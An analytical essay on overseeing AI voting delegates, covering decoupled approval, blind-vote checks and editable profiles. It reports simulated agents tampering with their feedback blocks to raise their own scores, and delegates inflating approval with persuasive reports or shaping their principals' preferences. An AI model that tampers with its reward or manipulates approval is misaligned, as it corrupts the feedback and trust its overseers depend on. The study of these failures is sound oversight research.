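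Suppose a principal likes votes for and against a grant equally, but every vote in favour comes with a cheerful message that adds one point to any rating she gives that day. The agent starts with an even chance of voting either way and uses the one-weight update described earlier, where a point of approval pushes the weight by 0.5 towards the vote she rated. With ordinary ratings, only votes in favour get the extra point. They make up half of all votes, so the average push towards favouring grants is 0.25. With decoupled approval, the extra point is added equally often to her answers about voting for and about voting against, so the pushes cancel.

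The researchers tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move to give itself a better score. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions did so in 18%, and one with decoupled approval did so in 6%. An agent whose training did not depend on the blocks also moved them in 6% of episodes. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a program rather than from people.

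The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Putting the principal in a good mood might do that, but an argument for a grant would not, because it raises her approval of voting in favour and lowers her approval of voting against. Decoupling therefore offers little protection against a persuasive report unless the software also withholds the report. Decoupling also helps less as the agent grows more certain. If the agent votes in favour with probability 0.95, the vote it asks about will differ from the vote it casts less than 10% of the time.

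The method also assumes that the person knows the situation well enough to judge an action accurately, which is hard for someone who delegated to avoid studying it. The work described here did not test the method with delegates, and the apple-collecting agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. For a delegate, the most practical lesson may be to ask the person about an unsigned contract as well as the signed one, without letting the agent choose which contracts to ask about.

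### When to ask

Vitalik Buterin's proposal for personal voting agents has them ask the person when they are unsure how she would vote. A simple version of the rule is to ask whenever

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong vote > cost of asking

where p is the agent's probability that its choice matches hers. If a wrong vote is as bad for her as losing an hour, and answering takes her six minutes, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.90. After one plain approval, an agent with a belief of 0.73 would still ask, but after a careful blind vote had moved it to 0.95, it would decide alone.

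People may welcome these questions at first. All of Fell's participants initially preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust.

The rule fails when an agent is confident and wrong. After five approvals of persuasively reported votes, the agent with the old rating model was 99% sure of a belief that warranted only 64% confidence, so it would never have asked. There is a similar risk on the live website described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), where agents keep notes on their users and contribute opinions to discussions on their behalf. An agent joins a discussion by itself only if it judges its notes sufficient. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions contributed this way began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes. Opinions that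 agents wrote by themselves were also more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). Some of the similarity may reflect real agreement between users, and only 33 opinions followed an interview, but the pattern suggests that the language model was filling gaps in what the agents knew.

Questions about uncertain cases help train a delegate but are a poor measure of its performance, because they miss confident mistakes and make the delegate look worse than it is on ordinary cases. Random blind votes cover both the cases where the delegate is uncertain and those where it is confident. Because the software chooses the cases, the delegate also can't avoid bad ratings by referring every difficult case back to its principal.

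Habermolt also sends each user a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions. A language model compares the actions with the agent's notes and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This directs the user's attention to likely errors, but it cannot catch an error in the notes themselves, because an action based on a false note still matches the notes. Even with the emails, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Low and colleagues suggest prompting people while they are on the site and contacting them sooner about risky actions.

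Timing also affects what a rating measures. A principal can rate the decision before the results arrive and rate the results separately afterward, which reduces outcome bias in the first rating. The principal could revise that first rating if someone later discovers a fact that was already true at the time of the decision, such as what a document contained.

### How far one rating should move the model

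An agent that doesn't know how persuasive its reports are should learn less from each approval. Suppose it thinks its reports are equally likely to be plain or persuasive, in the sense of the earlier example. One approval then raises its probability that she favours grants from 0.50 to 0.61, instead of 0.73. Five approvals in a row raise it to only 0.74, instead of 0.99, because they are also evidence that the reports are persuasive. Limiting each rating's influence by a fixed amount would also slow the error, but enough approvals would still raise the probability past any threshold.

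Text profiles need similar restraint, because a single comment can become a rule. One of Fell's participants opposed a special tariff for poorer households, and the software added this to the agent's description. In a later test, the agent opposed a proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral. The note would have been safer if it had recorded the case it came from and applied only to similar cases until a second answer supported it.

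Low and colleagues propose that people who change an agent's opinion should say whether "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind". The first suggests that an old note was false and that earlier decisions may need review. The second suggests that the note was true when the agent wrote it, so the agent needs a new entry but no correction to its past record. Habermolt cannot yet distinguish the two. It also does not apply corrections to an agent's earlier contributions, so the more an agent has done, the more its user has to fix by hand. Many of a delegate's past votes will be impossible to change.

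### Letting principals read and correct the profile

A principal can correct a wrong line in a text profile only if she can find it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) recommends that users be able to inspect and edit what an agent remembers. It warns that developers could discourage this by putting the controls deep in a settings menu, and suggests that regulators stop developers from hiding the controls this way.

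Telling an agent that it was wrong may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested two agent programs that carry notes from one conversation to the next. On later questions in the same subject area, spoken retractions lowered one program's failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while explicit editing lowered them to 30.3%. Two rounds of explicit editing reduced failures in later conversations from 35.3% to 29.9% with that program and from 36.5% to 30.9% with the other, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. One strong instruction before the agents wrote their notes worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards, and it takes none of the user's time.

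Reading a profile is also a weak way to check its accuracy. Fell's participants mostly added details, and their corrections often toned down flattering statements. One was unsure about being "calm and emotionally stable" but was tempted to let it stand. Fell suggests that people may find general statements personally accurate because they are presented as personal, and may also think well of an agent because they helped to make it. He calls the process an "overtrust engine". On Habermolt, longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Both projects let people correct agents that spoke for them, so editable profiles have been tried out more than most of these designs, but neither project showed that the corrections improved agreement on new decisions.

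### Principals who have no settled view

Blind votes and careful questions work best when the principal has a preference to report, but many proposals involve matters she has never thought about. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying hiking boots who cannot say what lug depth (the depth of the tread) she wants because she has never heard of it. They argue that agents should help people construct preferences in such cases.

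They divide the features of a choice by what a person needs to form a view. She only needs to be asked about some, such as price. She needs to see examples of others, and she needs an explanation of a third group. A treasury vote could involve all three. A principal may know her spending limit, need to look at past workshops to decide whether she likes them, and need someone to explain what a token lock-up does before she can form a preference between a long one and a short one.

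In a test of the idea, 25 people were asked about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. When people asked for examples, they then stated a preference 85% of the time, and when they asked for an explanation, they did so 75% of the time. In a separate shopping test with simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When users had to learn what they wanted during a five-turn conversation, they and the model together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested volunteered technical explanations.

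These results show that current agents ask too much and explain too little, but they don't show whether an agent's explanations help a person discover her preferences or shape them. Each simulated user had a target item from the start, so learning could only uncover preferences the researchers had already fixed. In the human study, any stated preference counted as a success, even if a different explanation would have led to a different preference.

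An agent helps a principal construct a preference if she would reach roughly the same view from any accurate and reasonably complete account, but shapes her preference if her view depends on which agent did the explaining. An organisation could test for this by randomly giving members one of two accurate briefings on a proposal, one written by a supporter and one by an opponent, and comparing their votes. If the two groups voted alike, the briefings probably helped people work out what they wanted. A difference in votes would mean that a delegate that wrote its own briefings could choose its principal's preference for her.

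Individual cases are harder to judge. One of Fell's participants opposed automatic control of home appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that they really objected to control by an outside company. That looks like a discovery. The participant who dropped the remark about television may instead have been embarrassed into agreeing. Both were pleased with their agents, so we can't use their satisfaction to tell the two cases apart. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people also changed their own budgets, by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. Some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency, and the rest could be learning or persuasion.

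A delegate should therefore let its principal answer "I don't know", so that the software doesn't store an arbitrary click as a preference. Fell's agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. Developers can also check whether an agent is filling in missing preferences with the language model's own opinions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had a model vote on policies for people described in written profiles, and also recorded its votes without a profile. If a delegate's votes on unfamiliar subjects nearly always match that default, its principal's profile probably has little effect on them. The delegate could then abstain, or explain the issue and ask her, preferably using a briefing that someone else wrote. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that the Stanford class had the same difficulty. Claude sometimes put into words a principle that felt right to them,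 but at other times they felt they were letting it think for them.

### The time that checking takes

A principal delegates because she has no time to study proposals, but she has to study some of them anyway to check the delegate carefully. If each proposal takes half an hour to read properly, 29 votes take 14.5 hours. Blind votes on one case in ten would take about an hour and a half, so the delegate would still save her most of that time. But a check with a margin of 10 points would need 45 hours of reading, about three times as long as casting all 29 votes herself.

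The number of blind votes she needs depends on the precision she wants and hardly at all on how many decisions the agent makes. If the agent makes 1,000 small purchases a year, checking it adds relatively little work, because 90 blind choices would cover only 9% of the purchases and each takes little thought. If the agent casts a few important votes, measuring it precisely takes more effort than it saves. The principal then has to rely on pooled checks, on a handful of blind votes that would expose a very poor agent, or on voting herself when the stakes are high.

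A principal who skips the checks may also become a worse judge of her agent. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) warns that investors who hand every decision to an AI representative may disengage further and, over time, become less able to understand and decide on the issues. Occasional blind votes would keep a principal in practice, but Habermolt's record suggests that few people will check an agent if they have to remember to do it. A delegate could require its principal to cast a few blind votes a year before it renews its own authority. A principal unwilling to do that could limit the delegate to small grants, where a mistake she never notices does less harm.
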